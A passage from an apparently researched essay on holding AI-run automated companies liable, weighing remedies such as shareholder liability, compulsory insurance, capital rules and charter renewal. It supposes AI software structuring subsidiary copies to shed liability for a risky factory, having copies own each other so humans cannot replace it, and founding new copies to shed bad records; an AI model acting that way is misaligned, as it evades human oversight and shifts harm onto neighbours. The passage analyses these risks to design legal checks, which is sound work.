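People harmed by the fire can sue the copy, probably in the country where the fire happened. It has no directors to sue. The British parent is a shareholder, so it normally loses only what it invested. Courts sometimes disregard this limit when people abuse a company's separate legal status, but merely founding a subsidiary that could fail isn't abuse.

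The neighbours might do better to argue that the parent itself was careless. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. Such a case depends largely on how far the parent took part in running the relevant operations. The neighbours would have a fairly strong argument if the parent's software directly managed the battery factory, but the answer is less clear if an identical but separate program managed it. Vedanta settled before trial, so the courts never decided how much involvement would have made it liable.

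They could also sue whoever made the software. If the factory is in the EU, new rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 may help, because they let people claim for harm from defective software without proving negligence. But if the battery company wrote its own software, they would again have to seek compensation from the parent.

Several people could stop the copy, though mostly after the fire. Local officials can close the factory. Neighbours who are owed money can ask a court to wind up the company, and a human liquidator then takes over from the software and sells what is left. The parent's shareholders could replace the copy's software if the parent still owns the copy, but not if the software had arranged for two copies to own each other, as in Bayern's second method. These measures would not prevent the parent from founding another copy the next day, unless the parent's human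 director or shareholders intervened.

A growth objective also gives the software a reason to choose this structure. Suppose the factory is expected to earn £2 million, not counting a 5 per cent chance of the £80 million fire. If the parent had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost of the fire would be £4 million, so it shouldn't build. If it can lose only the £8 million that belongs to the copy, the expected cost is £400,000 and the factory looks profitable.

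### Comparing the remedies

Here is roughly how some possible laws would change the outcome for the neighbours:

| Remedy | What the neighbours get | Who could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | £8m | Nobody inside the copy |
| Shareholders pay for harm | Up to £80m, if the parent has it | The parent |
| Capital of at least £50m | At most £50m | Nobody new |
| Insurance for £50m | £58m | The insurer |
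| A named responsible person | £8m, plus what that person can pay | That person |
| Renewal of the company's purpose every five years | £8m | Whoever renews it |

Armour and Eidenmüller consider making shareholders pay for such harm in proportion to their shares. If the parent owns the whole copy, it would owe the missing £72 million, so its software could no longer ignore most of the risk. But if the parent is also short of money, the rule works only if the parent's own shareholders must pay too. They worry that owners will hide behind chains of foreign companies. The pair of LLCs that own each other may have no solvent shareholder.

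They reject high capital requirements because the money may be gone before anyone is hurt. The table gives £50 million as the maximum because the copy might have lost most of that sum in a bad year. High capital requirements would also keep out small firms with safe products.

They prefer compulsory liability insurance, with minimum cover that depends on the type of business. An insurer that sees a 5 per cent chance of paying out £50 million would charge at least £2.5 million a year, more than the factory is expected to earn. It would charge a safer factory less. The copy would also need proof of insurance before it could register, so insurers could slow replication without anyone judging the company's purpose.

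Identical software could make this insurance hard to provide, because one shared mistake could burn down several factories in the same week. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give an example from finance, where automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes. Insurers might therefore refuse to cover more than a few copies, or require the copies to run different software.

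Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make AI agents accountable. The law could require an agent to be registered to an identified person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. Or the law could make agents legal persons, with assets that a court can seize. A fully automated company is already a legal person, so the second approach would mainly require it to keep enough assets where a court can seize them.

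Argentina's proposed amendments would require automated companies to have responsible humans, but few legal systems hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or control. Hadfield and Koh expect this to become a problem as people give agents more general instructions, such as "go make $1 million". A responsible person who can't stop the software is little more than a scapegoat. To be a real check on it, they would need access to its records, the right to refuse new copies and a way to switch it off.

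Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences, similar to those for lawyers, for agents that do sensitive work, and records of how agents have behaved. A record could help an insurer or a trading partner avoid a reckless company. However, a company might falsify its record, and permanent blacklisting could be too harsh for an accidental breach of contract. If a company founds copies of itself, the law would also have to decide whether each copy starts with a clean record. If it does, a company could easily escape a bad record by founding a new copy.

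Requiring companies to renew their charters periodically would address the objective itself. Legislatures used to grant some companies charters for a fixed term. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1791 and let the charter expire in 1811. A modern version could require people to confirm or change an automated company's purpose every five years, though that may be too long for a fast-growing company. Renewal wouldn't compensate neighbours for harm, so it would have to be combined with insurance.

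These remedies do little if companies can avoid them by registering elsewhere. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for investment by offering lax rules, at least at first, and call it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation. They are more hopeful about the EU, which can bind all its members.

Even without full international agreement, a country can require insurance for every factory on its territory, wherever the owner is registered, just as countries require insurance for foreign cars on their roads. Requiring a human director is harder, because the law of the place where a company is registered usually governs who runs it. An online business with rented servers and no factory could avoid the insurance rule too, unless payment firms refused to deal with uninsured companies.
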